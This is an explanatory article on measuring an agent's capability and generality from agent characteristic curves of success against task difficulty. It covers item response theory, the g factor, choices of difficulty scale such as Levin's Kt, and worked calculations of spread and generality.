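# Measuring an agent's generality from how its success falls with task difficulty

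## What the method measures and where it came from

Universal psychometrics is the attempt to measure the cognitive abilities of any person, animal, AI system or group on common scales. One line of work within it, led by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València, splits an agent's general intelligence into two numbers, capability and generality. Capability is how far up a scale of difficulty the agent succeeds, and generality is how completely it succeeds below that point. Both come from the agent characteristic curve, which plots the agent's success rate against task difficulty.

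### Two agents with the same score

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, imagine two agents that answer the same 24 questions, four in each of six tasks. Each agent gets 15 right, an average of 0.625. The task scores that fit their averages and variances are these, from best to worst:

| | Right answers per task (out of 4) | Average | Variance across tasks |
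|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 0.625 | 0.016 |
| Agent 2 | 4, 4, 4, 3, 0, 0 | 0.625 | 0.203 |

Which of them is more general?

The data for an answer come from a response matrix, a table with one row per agent and one column per item (a single question or task instance). Each cell holds a score from 0 for failure to 1 for success. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data* now teaches students of AI evaluation that this is the universal data structure of their field. Averaging a row discards the pattern of scores within it, so here the two agents' averages tie. The variance seems more promising. It is much lower for Agent 1, which gets something right in every task, so by that measure Agent 1 is the more general of the two.

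Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think this reading is wrong. Comparing variances assumes that 0.75 on one task is worth the same as 0.75 on another, which is almost never true. It also assumes that the items are grouped correctly. The 24 items could just as well be sorted into four domains, A to D. Agent 1 failed every item in domain D, which the six-task grouping hid. Dropping the groups doesn't help either, because the variance of right-or-wrong answers is p(1 − p), where p is the average. Two agents with equal averages therefore have equal variances (about 0.23 here).

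The most damaging assumption is that all the tasks are about equally hard. Grouping them into low, medium and high difficulty shows that Agent 2 is reliable on the easy tasks but its success drops sharply on the harder ones. Agent 1 is inconsistent at every level, including the easy one.

Under the 2021 paper's definition, this makes Agent 2 the more general agent. The paper's central claim is that an agent with limited resources is fully general if it solves everything up to some level of difficulty, whatever that level is. No agent with bounded memory, energy or computation can solve every problem, so a definition that required this would count no agent as general. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) uses pocket calculators as an example. An ordinary calculator seems general, at least for multiplication, even though it runs out of capacity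 when numbers are too long. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not seem very general, because it would fail on problems no more demanding than the ones it solves.

The argument also has an evolutionary version. Suppose three situations are equally common and equally rewarding, but one is much more demanding than the other two. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues expect a species that copes with the two less demanding situations to do better than a species that copes only with the demanding one.

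Generality in this sense does not require much capability. An assistant that could do a very wide range of simple tasks, and nothing else, would be highly general. The definition depends heavily on the difficulty labels, though. If the items of domain D had been the hardest of the 24, Agent 1's record would look much more like that of an ordinary agent that fails when tasks get too hard for it.

### Item response theory and its mirror image

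Psychometrics, the science of mental testing, has long had a way of taking difficulty into account. Item response theory (IRT) models the chance of a correct answer as a function of the person's ability and a few properties of the item. The common three-parameter version is

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is its discrimination (how sharply it separates people just above its difficulty from people just below) and c is the chance of guessing right. If c is 0, a person whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an even chance. One more unit of ability raises that chance to 0.88 when the discrimination is 2, but only to 0.62 when it is 0.5.

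Plotting the formula against ability for a fixed item gives a rising S-shaped curve, called the item characteristic curve. Plotting it against difficulty for a fixed person gives a falling S-shaped curve, since success is high on easy items and drops as they get harder. This falling curve is the model's version of the agent characteristic curve.

Ability and difficulty can't be observed directly. The usual estimation procedure starts with a rough estimate of each person's ability, such as their number of correct answers. It fits the items to those abilities, refits the abilities to the items, and repeats until the estimates settle. The resulting abilities are relative to the people tested, so they are hard to compare with those of another population, even one that took the same items. AI researchers now use IRT to check whether individual benchmark questions work as intended. *AI Evaluation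 Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) cautions that IRT models with a single ability need careful validation that one ability does drive the answers.

The bigger obstacle to answering the question about the two agents is that many IRT models give each item its own slope, called discrimination, but give the person no corresponding parameter. These models therefore cannot represent differences in steepness between people. In *I.G*, a set of research notes, Hernández-Orallo (2018) observes that an agent that does better on hard items than on easy ones counts in such models as an aberration, or simply as a bad fit. Items have difficulty and discrimination, while agents have only ability, which corresponds to difficulty. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo present generality as the missing fourth indicator, which would correspond to discrimination.

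### Why the g factor gives no individual a degree of generality

More than a century ago the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one cognitive test usually did well on others. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. Spearman explained it with the g factor, a single statistical factor that accounts for much of the variation in test scores across a population. Researchers have replicated the finding many times, and many equate g with general intelligence.

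But g describes a set of people taking a set of tests, and it may go up or down if either set changes. Psychologists still dispute whether it is weaker among abler people. An individual can have a g score, an estimate of how much of the factor the person has. This score doesn't show how general the person is, because two people with the same score can differ in the same way as the two agents, with one performing evenly and the other failing a particular kind of task every time.

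Hernández-Orallo gives an extreme case, a population made of copies of an agent that answers everything correctly. Each copy has a different amount of random error added to its answers. Copies with less error score higher on every test, so, given enough items, the tests correlate perfectly and g explains all the variation in scores. Yet each copy fails at random, as often on trivial items as on hard ones, so no individual in the population has any generality.

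A population of fully general agents would produce a positive manifold, although a positive manifold is only weak evidence that the agents are general. In such a population, the more capable agents would solve everything that the less capable ones solve, so no two items could correlate negatively. Hernández-Orallo calculates that if difficulties and capabilities both follow the same normal distribution, the average correlation between items is around 0.47.

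The way psychologists build tests adds to the problem. They drop items that everybody solves or everybody fails, because these items don't reveal the differences between people from which g is calculated. But the easy items are needed to judge a single agent's generality, because gaps like Agent 1's reduce generality most when they occur on easy items.

### Common scales for animals, people and machines

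The dependence on a population is a serious problem for AI systems because they have no natural population. A developer can easily make a thousand near-copies of one program, and including them would change any statistic that depends on which other systems were tested.

This is much of the motive for universal psychometrics, which Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and Hernández-Lloreda set out in *Universal psychometrics* (2014) as a way to measure abilities across what they call the machine kingdom. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had already argued in *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) that more and more kinds of system, including swarms and hybrids, now complete the same tasks, and that tests must become general enough to cover them all.

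Different species can often be given the same task easily, but it is hard to find a scale on which their results mean the same thing. In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, first posted in March 2015 and dated 2018 in its current version, Hernández-Orallo uses the example of Talon, a dolphin in Florida, and Ana, a sea lion in Valencia. Experimenters tested both on judging relative quantity. Talon saw two boards with different numbers of dots and got a reward for choosing the one with fewer. Chimpanzees, pigeons and salamanders have taken similar tests, and it is fairly easy to write a computer program that solves the task perfectly. Difficulty is central to the research programme because, if it comes from the task, it stays the same whoever takes the test.

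In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) distinguishes task-oriented evaluation, which measures how well a system does the job its designers built it for, from ability-oriented evaluation, which measures what the system can do more broadly. A benchmark average can be adequate for task-oriented evaluation, but assessing generality is a form of ability-oriented evaluation.

### From person response curves to a generality score

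The curve long predates universal psychometrics. Trabin and Weiss (1979), in *The Person Response Curve*, trace it to the early 1940s, when the psychometrician Mosier borrowed methods from psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli. Mosier modelled one person's proportion of correct answers as a function of item difficulty, and used it to estimate the person's ability and how much the person varied around that level. The ability estimate had a reliability of 0.88, but the variability estimate had a reliability of only 0.55. Trabin and Weiss suspect that this low reliability is why nobody pursued the idea for the next thirty years.

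Louis Guttman described the ideal case in 1944. When items are ordered from easiest to hardest, each person's answers in a perfect Guttman pattern are right up to some point and wrong after it. Guttman charted such patterns in a scalogram, which, according to a passage quoted in *Simple Pictures are Guttman's Ideal*, had one row for each type of person and one column for each category of item. Plotted against difficulty, each row is a step from 1 to 0. Real answers seldom fit the pattern exactly, but Hernández-Orallo later took this step shape as the mark of full generality.

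Interest in individual curves revived in the 1970s, helped by computerised testing. In 1973 Weiss proposed sorting items into layers by difficulty and drawing a "trace line" of each person's success in each layer. Lumsden independently proposed the same plot a few years later and explained a gradual fall in success as tremor, meaning that the person's ability shifts from moment to moment during the test. Trabin and Weiss then drew curves for 151 college students who had answered 216 vocabulary items, and found that the three-parameter IRT model predicted over 90% of the curves well.

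These researchers mostly wanted to use the curve to check whether a test suited the person taking it. In *The person response function as a tool in person-fit research*, Sijtsma and Meijer (2001) explain that too many misses on easy items suggest carelessness, and too many successes on hard items suggest guessing. A curve that rises with difficulty may mean that the items measure different traits.

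Carroll (1990), in *Estimating Item and Ability Parameters in Homogeneous Tests*, came closer to treating steepness as interesting in itself. Carroll also noted that one person's answers are zeros and ones, which make a usable curve only after averaging over items of similar difficulty. But Carroll took steepness to be a property of the ability being tested, perhaps high for telling musical pitches apart and low for vocabulary, and assumed it was the same for everyone. Many fit statistics in this tradition would even flag a perfect step from success to failure as suspiciously regular.

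Hernández-Orallo came to the curve another way, through the C-test, in which the subject continues a series of letters. The difficulty of each series depended on the length and running time of the programs that could generate it, not on how people performed. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) describes how the test was scored. The tester finds the share of series that the subject continues correctly at each level of difficulty, then adds up the shares, optionally giving harder levels more weight. In preliminary experiments, people's success fell as difficulty rose and was very low from level 8 on. Their results correlated with their IQ test scores.

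The 2014 paper on universal psychometrics turned this kind of plot into a general tool called the agent response curve, modeled on the item curves in IRT. The 2015 paper worked out how to draw it for whole tasks and for single instances of a task. At this stage, no score measured the shape of the curve. The C-test note, from December 2014, has a drawing of two curves with the same area beneath them, one for an agent better at easy tasks and the other for an agent better at difficult ones. Hernández-Orallo wrote there that which of these matters more depends on what the evaluator is interested in.

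In March 2018, *I.G.* dropped that neutrality and introduced the first generality score for an individual agent. It too opens with two agents that tie, both averaging 0.8 on five tasks. One scores from 0.75 to 0.85 on every task, and the other has four perfect scores and a zero. Here the more even agent does seem more general, but Hernández-Orallo points out that this intuition holds only when the tasks are about equally hard, and that a small variance would be unnatural over a wide range of difficulties. The new score replaces variance with a measure of how close the agent's curve comes to a step. Later that year, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo applied the same idea, with a different formula, to AI programs playing video games.

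The 2021 paper, published in *Scientific Reports* with co-authors from psychology and AI, applied the measure to people, rats, monkeys and machines, and included an example in which the even performer loses. Others have since used the curve, including *On the Measure of a Model* (2025), which argues that evaluation cannot be coherent without some notion of generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues make the narrower claim that their metric describes how an agent's successes are spread over difficulty. They do not offer it as a replacement for the psychologists' idea of a broad mental capacity that influences performance on many kinds of task.

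## Choosing a difficulty scale

A tester who is free to choose the difficulty labels can make almost any agent look perfectly general. Take Agent 1, the inconsistent performer that got 15 of the 24 questions right, and suppose it would give the same answers if asked again. Label its 15 right answers difficulty 1 and its nine wrong answers difficulty 2. Its agent characteristic curve is now a step, with complete success at 1 and complete failure at 2, and retesting will confirm the step every time. Swap the labels and the same answers give the worst possible curve, with success only on the hard questions. (An agent that errs at random is harder to flatter this way, because labels fitted to one run will not fit the next.)

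The formulas take the difficulty function, which assigns each item a difficulty h, as an input, so they don't prevent a tester from basing it on the answers of the agent under test. The tester therefore has to fix the function without looking at those answers. In the 2018 notes, Hernández-Orallo asks for difficulty measures that are independent of the agents being evaluated, or at least fair to them.

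A measure of difficulty can be intrinsic or extrinsic. Intrinsic difficulty is based on the item itself or the resources needed to solve it, while extrinsic difficulty is based on how other agents perform on the item.

### Scales built from the items

In Elithorn's Perceptual Mazes, a person succeeds by finding a route through a lattice that collects the maximum number of yellow dots. Earlier research had linked a maze's difficulty to its size, the density of its dots and the number of steps it needs. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave people 23 of these mazes, with difficulties from 8.88 to 19.41. Nobody saw a trivial maze, so the data can't show whether someone who failed a maze at difficulty 9 would have solved one at 2. They advise testers to include items easy enough for every agent to get full marks and items hard enough that every agent gets the minimum score.

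Memory load gives an even simpler scale. In the odour span task, a rat has to tell a new odour from one it has already met, and a trial's difficulty is the number of odours the rat has met so far. The rats in one experiment worked through as many as 72. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues grouped the trials in tens and gave each group its average number of earlier odours (5.5, 15.5 and so on). This scale has the advantage of referring to memory without assuming anything about how a rat's brain stores smells. But the count only goes up as the session goes on, so a tired rat would fail in the same places as a rat with a full memory.

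Perception tasks need a different scale. In one object-recognition experiment, the experimenters showed people, macaques and neural networks a distorted picture of an object for 100 milliseconds, then had them choose which of two clear pictures matched it. They derived difficulty from four measurable attributes of the distortion.

Each of these scales measures difficulty only within its own task. We can't use them to compare the difficulty of 20 odours with that of a distorted image of a zebra, so putting an agent's scores on both tasks on one curve requires a further assumption.

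### Levin's Kt

The most ambitious attempt at a common currency comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. That length is called Kolmogorov complexity. It ignores running time, and no program can compute it in general. Levin's Kt, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds the running time:

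Kt = the minimum, over all acceptable solutions p, of L(p) + log₂ S(p)

L(p) is the length of the solution in bits and S(p) is the number of computational steps it takes.

Kt adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length because the sum reflects how much work a blind search would take to find the solution. Suppose a solver knows nothing about a problem and just tries programs. There are about 2^L programs of length L, and running each of them for S steps takes about 2^L × S steps in all. Kt is the binary logarithm of that total, L + log₂ S. Each additional unit of difficulty therefore doubles the search, so a series of difficulty 12 takes about eight times as much searching as a series of difficulty 9.

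Hernández-Orallo compares two letter series of the kind that the C-test uses:

- aaaaaaa
- aacaeag

A program for the first series only has to keep writing a. A program for the second has to alternate between two rules: write a letter that moves forward two places each time (a, c, e, g), then write an a. The next letter is a in both series, but the second series takes a longer program to produce. With invented numbers, a 6-bit program that runs for 8 steps would give a difficulty of 6 + 3 = 9, and a 10-bit program that runs for 16 steps would give 10 + 4 = 14.

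A difficulty scale should measure the complexity of the solution, which can be far lower than the complexity of the task. A very short program can solve a huge maze if keeping one hand on the right-hand wall leads to the exit. Hernández-Orallo states in the C-test note that a problem with a simple solution should not count as difficult. Scales based on surface features such as size can break this rule without anyone noticing.

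If difficulty is the length of the shortest acceptable program, ignoring running time, then an agent that is itself an 80-bit program must fail every task harder than 80. Any task it solves has an acceptable solution of 80 bits, so that task's difficulty is at most 80. Every agent's curve therefore reaches zero somewhere, and the area under it is finite. This isn't guaranteed with Kt, which also counts running time, because a very short program can solve some very hard tasks by running for an enormous time. The tester then has to limit the number of steps or set a maximum difficulty.

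If a task has graded results, the tester must choose a pass mark, the lowest acceptable result, before the task has a difficulty. The difficulty of Pac-Man, for example, depends on how many points the player has to score. A higher pass mark makes it a different, harder task.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language, or in theoretical terms on the reference machine. By a classic theorem, switching between two universal languages changes the length of the shortest program by no more than a fixed constant, roughly the length of a translator between them. If the constant is 10 bits, the switch hardly affects the order of tasks whose difficulties are in the hundreds and far apart, but it can completely reorder tasks with difficulties below 10. Hernández-Orallo concedes that the scores of very limited systems will depend most on the choice of language.

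Kt also takes a lot of computation to calculate. The C-test note quotes an estimate that grading a 15-symbol program for the test took over two trillion program runs. Hernández-Orallo answers that testers can do this work once, before anyone takes the test, and that psychometricians already spend most of their effort on preparing good items.

### Why one item has no difficulty alone

An agent characteristic curve needs a difficulty value for every item, but computational difficulty suits whole tasks better than single items. Hernández-Orallo discusses the divisions 6/3 and 1252/626. If a test contained only 1252/626, a program that printed "2" would pass it, and the division would be no harder than 6/3. It is harder only when it belongs to a task with many other divisions.

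Even then, the order of difficulty depends on the method. Long division makes the third item, 13528/13528, the most laborious of the three, but people find it the easiest because they use the shortcut that equal numbers divide to give 1. An algorithm with different shortcuts would put the items in a different order. The regular look of 13528/13528 doesn't settle its difficulty either, since 13528 to the power of 13528 looks just as regular and nobody would call it easy.

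The dot-comparison task that Talon the dolphin took has the same problem. All the boards are about equally easy for a program that counts the dots. Another program samples random points on each board and picks the board where fewer land on black. It is right about 87% of the time with 100 points per board, about 75% with 10, and 57.5% with one. For this program, difficulty depends on how much the boards differ in total black area.

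Hernández-Orallo proposes defining an item's difficulty relative to its task. Each level of error tolerance has a simplest program, meaning the one with the lowest sum of length and log steps that solves the whole task within that tolerance. When the tolerance is loose, these programs are crude and cover only the most typical items. As it tightens, they get longer and cover more. An item's difficulty is the length plus log steps of the simplest of these programs that handles it. On this definition, a hard item is a rare exception that only an elaborate general method covers. Some items may get no value because none of the programs covers them. Hernández-Orallo offers the definition as a guide to building a scale for a particular purpose and doesn't claim it is final.

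### Scales built from other agents

Often no intrinsic difficulty scale is available, and the only data are scores. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues list five ways to get difficulty from other agents' results. The minimum numbers are partly rules of thumb.

| Route | Where the difficulty comes from | Fewest agents | Fewest items | Dependent on the population? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic scale, for comparison | The item or the resources it needs | 1 | 5 | No |
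| Opponent's score | The average performance of the opponent | 5 | None given (opponents are the items) | Yes |
| Reference agent | The percentage of agents that do worse than one chosen agent | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| Ranks | The rank that an agent has to reach among the others | 20 | 5 | Yes |
| Reference distribution | The quantile to reach in a distribution chosen beforehand | 1 | 5 | No |
| Item response theory | A difficulty value fitted to all the answers | Far more than 200 | 20 | Yes |

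The opponent route suits chess and other contests, where beating a strong player counts as solving a hard item.

In the reference-agent approach, the chosen agent sets the pass mark. Suppose 23 programs play a set of video games and a human player is the reference. A program succeeds on a game if it does at least as well as the human, so if 18 of the programs do worse, the game's difficulty is 78%. This scale depends on all the programs as well as the reference agent. Because difficulty is the percentage of programs that fail, the group's average success curve must fall by construction as difficulty rises, however erratic the individual programs are.

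The rank route splits each task into several items. With ten cut-offs, "play this game" becomes "beat the bottom tenth of players at this game", "beat the bottom fifth", and so on. The reference-distribution route does the same with cut-offs from a distribution the tester fixed in advance, so it works for a single agent.

Splitting tasks this way changes the meaning of generality. An agent that beats 60% of the others at a game has also beaten 50% and 40%, so its results on any one game form a perfect step. Its overall curve is an average of these steps and can never rise with difficulty, so no agent can have negative generality. If the cut-offs are finely spaced and the same for every game, the definitions also imply that the spread of the curve (how far it departs from a single step) equals the standard deviation of the agent's ranks across games. An agent that is exactly average at everything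 is then fully general. This is close to the comparison of variances that the 24-question example was meant to discredit, although ranks do make scores on different games comparable.

Item response theory needs by far the most agents, because it has to estimate each agent's ability and each item's difficulty at the same time. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo warn that all the indicators in their video-game study may change when the set of programs changes.

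When difficulty is measured by how many programs in a population fail an item, changing the population can reverse which items count as hard. Suppose 8 out of 10 programs solve item A and only 2 solve item B, so B is harder. If we add 20 copies of a program that solves B and fails A, B has 22 successes out of 30 and A has 8, so A becomes the harder item. A program that solves A and fails B had a perfect step on the original scale, but now it solves the hard item and fails the easy one, though the program hasn't changed. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give the same warning about copies of a very specialised agent.

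A partial remedy is to estimate difficulties from one population of agents, hold them fixed, and then test an agent from outside that population. The new agent can't influence its own scale, so the relabelling trick fails. But the scale still reflects the strengths and weaknesses of the agents used to set it, and results on scales from different populations remain hard to compare. Hernández-Orallo makes this last point about the 2005 and 2015 computer chess championships, which had different entrants.

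Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, considers population-based difficulty a poor fit for AI in general. It works for people because the human population is large and mostly static, but AI systems are few and constantly changing, so item difficulties may change too often to be useful. Burden prefers to compare systems against a fixed standard, but admits that this requires a much better understanding of the property being measured.

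### The same classifiers on two scales

Intrinsic scales avoid population effects, but they don't all agree. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show this with the iris dataset, which contains 150 flowers from three species. A classifier names the species from the length and width of the petals and sepals. Hernández-Orallo's released code for the analysis lists 473 classifiers from OpenML, a public repository of machine learning experiments. The published analysis excludes those with an accuracy below 0.35, about what blind guessing would achieve, and keeps 419.

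The paper uses two measures of how hard a flower is to classify. The neighbour measure is the proportion of the ten most similar flowers that belong to a different species, so a flower scores 0 if all ten belong to its own. The tree-depth measure uses a full decision tree, which sorts flowers with a sequence of tests such as "is the petal longer than this?", and counts the tests on the flower's path to a leaf of the tree.

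The results below use normalised generality γ, which is +1 when success drops from 1 to 0 in a single step as difficulty rises, 0 when success is unrelated to difficulty, and −1 when the agent succeeds only on the hardest items. Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty.

| | Neighbour measure | Tree-depth measure |
|---|---|---|
| Mean γ | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between γ and capability | −0.32 | 0.11 |
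| Most capable classifier | Neural network | Linear discriminant |
| Most general classifier | Naive Bayes tree | Support vector machine |

Each classifier's answers are the same in both columns. On both scales, most classifiers do better on the easy flowers, so that broad finding is fairly robust, but the finer findings depend on the scale. More capable classifiers tend to be less general on the neighbour measure but, if anything, slightly more general on the tree-depth measure. Across the two scales, four different methods take the four top places.

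One scale bases difficulty on classifying by similarity, and the other, tree depth, bases it on classifying by a sequence of tests. The scales don't simply favour classifiers that work the same way, since the most general classifier on the tree-depth scale is not a tree. Still, there is no obvious reason to call either scale the true one.

Tree depth has a higher mean γ, but trying several scales and keeping the one with the highest γ repeats the relabelling trick, with 419 agents instead of one. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues do treat mean γ as a sign of how much of a population's behaviour the difficulty measure explains, and a very low value is a fair reason to doubt a scale. Anyone reporting how general these classifiers are should choose the scale before comparing γ values, or report results for both scales.

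### What a unit of difficulty is worth

Two scales can put every item in the same order and still give different scores, because the distances between items differ. Suppose one scale is a simple count h, such as the number of things to remember, and runs from 0 to 15. Another scale could use log₂(1 + h), which runs from 0 to 4.

A perfect step stays a perfect step, because it depends only on the order. Its capability changes, from 3 to 2 in the case of Agent W below. For imperfect agents the ranking can change too. These four invented agents show how (a smaller spread means more generality):

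| Agent | Success | Capability, count | Capability, log | Spread, count | Spread, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | Always up to 3, never beyond | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 40% of the time at every level up to 15 | 6 | 1.6 | 7.35 | 1.96 |
| Y | Always up to 1, half the time from 1 to 3, never beyond | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Z | Always up to 7, half the time from 7 to 11, never beyond | 9 | 3.29 | 2 | 0.29 |

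On the count, X is twice as capable as W, and Y is more general than Z. Both orderings reverse on the log scale. Normalised generality, γ, is unaffected by a change of unit, such as measuring in bytes instead of bits, but it also ranks Y and Z in opposite orders on the two scales.

The area under a curve gives equal weight to equal stretches of the scale. The stretch from 0 to 3 takes up a fifth of the count scale but half of the log scale, so the log scale gives easy items much more influence. The choice of scale therefore determines how much each level of difficulty matters. In the C-test note, Hernández-Orallo suggests that harder levels should count at least as much as easier ones, so that an agent able to do everything up to difficulty 2h gets double the score of an agent that stops at h, which only makes sense if items at 2h really are twice as hard as items at h.

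Hernández-Orallo acknowledges the problem and prefers scales with an additive unit, where each extra unit stands for the same amount of something. Kt arguably has such a unit, since each one doubles the search. So does a count of odours, since each unit is one more odour. But doubling the search and adding an odour are different notions of "the same amount", and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. A difficulty rating of "low, medium, high" has no unit, so it can support very little beyond the finding that an agent's curve is a step.

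### Hard for people or hard for machines

The sharpest disagreement is over whether human performance should set the difficulty scale for machines. One option Hernández-Orallo lists is to define an item's difficulty as the inverse of the average person's success on it.

The argument for basing difficulty on what people find hard is that it helps users predict what an agent can do. An agent with perfect generality that solves one task also solves every easier one, so a user who has seen it succeed once knows a lot about what else it can do. This is only useful if the user can tell which tasks are easier. Hardly anyone can estimate the Kt of a task, but most people have a fair idea of what they would find hard. Burden considers a version of the chess computer Deep Blue that could defeat a world champion but lose to an amateur. Such a record would violate what people understand by difficulty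 and surprise anyone who relied on the program. If a measure of generality is meant to help users anticipate such failures, its difficulty scale has to reflect their expectations.

The argument against a human difficulty scale is that machines have different strengths from people. Suppose a battery contains multiplications of long numbers and photographs of cats. Most people recognise a cat instantly and can't multiply twelve-digit numbers in their heads. A calculator succeeds on the items that are hard for people and fails on the easy ones, so on a human scale it looks extremely specialised. On a computational scale the order probably flips, because a program for multiplication is short and a program for recognising cats is long. The calculator's success would then fall in a perfect step, and it would look general even though it can do only one of the two tasks. This happens because the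 battery is narrow. A wider one would include many other tasks with solutions as short as the one for multiplication, and the calculator would fail nearly all of them.

Burden also questions whether a test that is valid for people is valid for machines, just as a dog's zero on a written intelligence test doesn't show that the dog has no intelligence. In the 1990s, computer models were beating most people at Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard test of abstract reasoning, but their designers had put a lot of their own intelligence into encoding the puzzles. People may find an item difficult because of a mental process that the machine doesn't use.

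Some researchers conclude that difficulty should not be measured by human performance. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues propose a human-agnostic test of frontier AI models, with problems of increasing complexity grounded in algorithmic information theory. For letter series at least, human-based and complexity-based scales roughly agree, since people did worse on the C-test as Kt rose.

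Burden's objection applies beyond the choice between people and machines, because any single objective scale assumes that items have the same order of difficulty for everyone. "What is the capital of France?" is easier for someone who lives nearby, and it may make no sense to give the question one difficulty for everyone. An agent with its own consistent ordering will look erratic on anybody else's scale. Hernández-Orallo points to ways of making tests fairer across very different subjects, such as using apparatus that is new to all of them or problems made of abstract elements that none of them has seen. These methods reduce the advantage of familiarity but can't do much about differences in how the subjects are built.

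A more flexible approach is to give difficulty several dimensions. Imagine an agent that solves every maze up to a certain size, however dense the dots, and none beyond it. If size and density are added into one number, a small dense maze can get the same difficulty as a large sparse one. The agent solves only the first, so its curve slopes gently and its generality looks mediocre. The curve would be a perfect step if it were plotted against size alone. Burden notes that separate dimensions also avoid having to trade off things that are hard to compare, and can show whether strength in one dimension makes up for weakness in another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) applies multiple demand scales to language models.

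Using several dimensions means giving up the single curve. The tester must either report a capability and a generality for each dimension or find a rule for combining them, which brings back the exchange-rate problem. Each dimension also still needs its own objective scale, as Burden points out. A tester who is free to add dimensions can also use them to explain failures away. For example, Agent 1 failed every question in domain D. If the tester adds a dimension called "demand for whatever domain D requires", that gap becomes a low capability on one scale instead of a lack of generality. This description may even be right if domain D draws on a real ability that can be measured on other tasks, but if the tester invented the dimension after seeing the answers, it is again just a new label for the failure.

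## Computing capability, spread and generality

Once every item has a difficulty h and a score from 0 to 1, the tester sorts the items by difficulty, groups them into bands and averages the agent's success in each band. These averages form the agent characteristic curve, ψ(h). Four formulas then turn the curve into scores:

- Capability: Ψ = ∫ψ(h) dh
- Moment: M = ∫h·ψ(h) dh
- Spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²)
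- Generality: Γ = 1/S

Both integrals start at difficulty 0. The formulas come from the 2018 notes, where Hernández-Orallo writes ψ for capability, z for spread and γ for 1/S. (Other formulas for generality, such as those in Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo and *On the Measure of a Model*, give different numbers for the same curve.)

Four invented agents will serve as examples. The difficulty scale runs from 0 to 4, in four bands that are each one unit wide.

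| Agent | Success in each band, easiest first | Ψ | M | S | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Infinite |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.83 | 0.35 |
| D | 1, 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.71 | 1.41 |

All four have the same capability. They differ only in where their successes lie on the scale.

### From answers to a curve

Each band needs several items, because otherwise chance alone can produce a step. Suppose the battery has four bands with one item each, and Agent B guesses every answer by tossing a coin. There are 16 equally likely patterns of answers, and five of them are perfect steps (none right, only the easiest right, and so on up to all four). B has a 31% chance of looking perfectly general. With five items at five different difficulties, the minimum recommended in the 2021 paper, the chance is still 19%. With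 ten items in each band, it is negligible.

Bands also stop the most common difficulty from dominating the result. If the battery has ten items in each band, Agent D gets half of them right. If it has 70 items in the easiest band and ten in each of the others, D gets 80% right. D's capability is 2 in both cases, because each band's weight depends on its width, not on how many items it contains.

Wide bands blur the curve, though. If an agent solves everything up to difficulty 1.5 and nothing beyond it, its true curve is a perfect step. With bands one unit wide, it scores 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, which gives a spread of 0.5 instead of 0. Bands half a unit wide would recover the step, but each would hold about half as many items.

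Some testers may put a point at the middle of each band and join the points with straight lines. Agent A's curve then slopes from 1 at difficulty 1.5 to 0 at difficulty 2.5, and its spread is 0.29. The drawing method affects the spread even when the agent is the same, so scores are comparable only if the tester drew all the curves the same way.

### Area, moment and spread

Capability is the area under the curve. Each band contributes its width times the success rate, so for Agent D the sum is 1 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 0 = 2. Success rates have no unit, so the area is in units of difficulty. If the curve is a perfect step, the area equals the difficulty at which the curve drops.

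The area doesn't depend on where the successes are, so the next step is to weight each success by its difficulty. For a flat band, this means multiplying its area by the difficulty at its middle. Agent D's moment is

M = (0.5 × 1) + (1.5 × 0.75) + (2.5 × 0.25) + (3.5 × 0) = 2.25

Dividing the moment by capability gives the average difficulty of the agent's successes, which Hernández-Orallo calls the expected difficulty, H. H is 1 for Agent A, 1.125 for D, 2 for B and 3 for C.

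A low average difficulty of successes can't measure generality by itself, because a more capable agent succeeds on harder items. The formula has to compare the moment M with the lowest moment possible for an agent of the same capability Ψ, which is the moment of a step. A step that drops at difficulty L has an area of L and a moment of L²/2, so 2M − Ψ² = L² − L² = 0. The average difficulty of its successes is L/2, half its capability. The square root in the formula for S converts the result back to units of difficulty, since M and Ψ² are both in squared units.

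For any other curve, the quantity under the square root measures how far the agent departs from the step with the same area. Write step(h) for that step, which is 1 up to Ψ and 0 beyond it. Its moment is Ψ²/2, so S² is twice the difference between the agent's moment and the step's. As the two areas are equal, subtracting the constant Ψ from h leaves this difference unchanged:

S² = 2 ∫(h − Ψ)(ψ(h) − step(h)) dh

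Both brackets are zero or negative below Ψ, because no success rate can exceed 1, and zero or positive above it. Their product is therefore never negative, so departures at different difficulties can't cancel out. Every failure below Ψ and every success above it adds to the spread in proportion to its distance from Ψ.

Agent D fails a quarter of the items in the second band, where difficulty averages half a unit below its capability, and solves a quarter of those in the third band, where difficulty averages half a unit above it. So S² = 2 × (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.5, and S = 0.71, as in the table.

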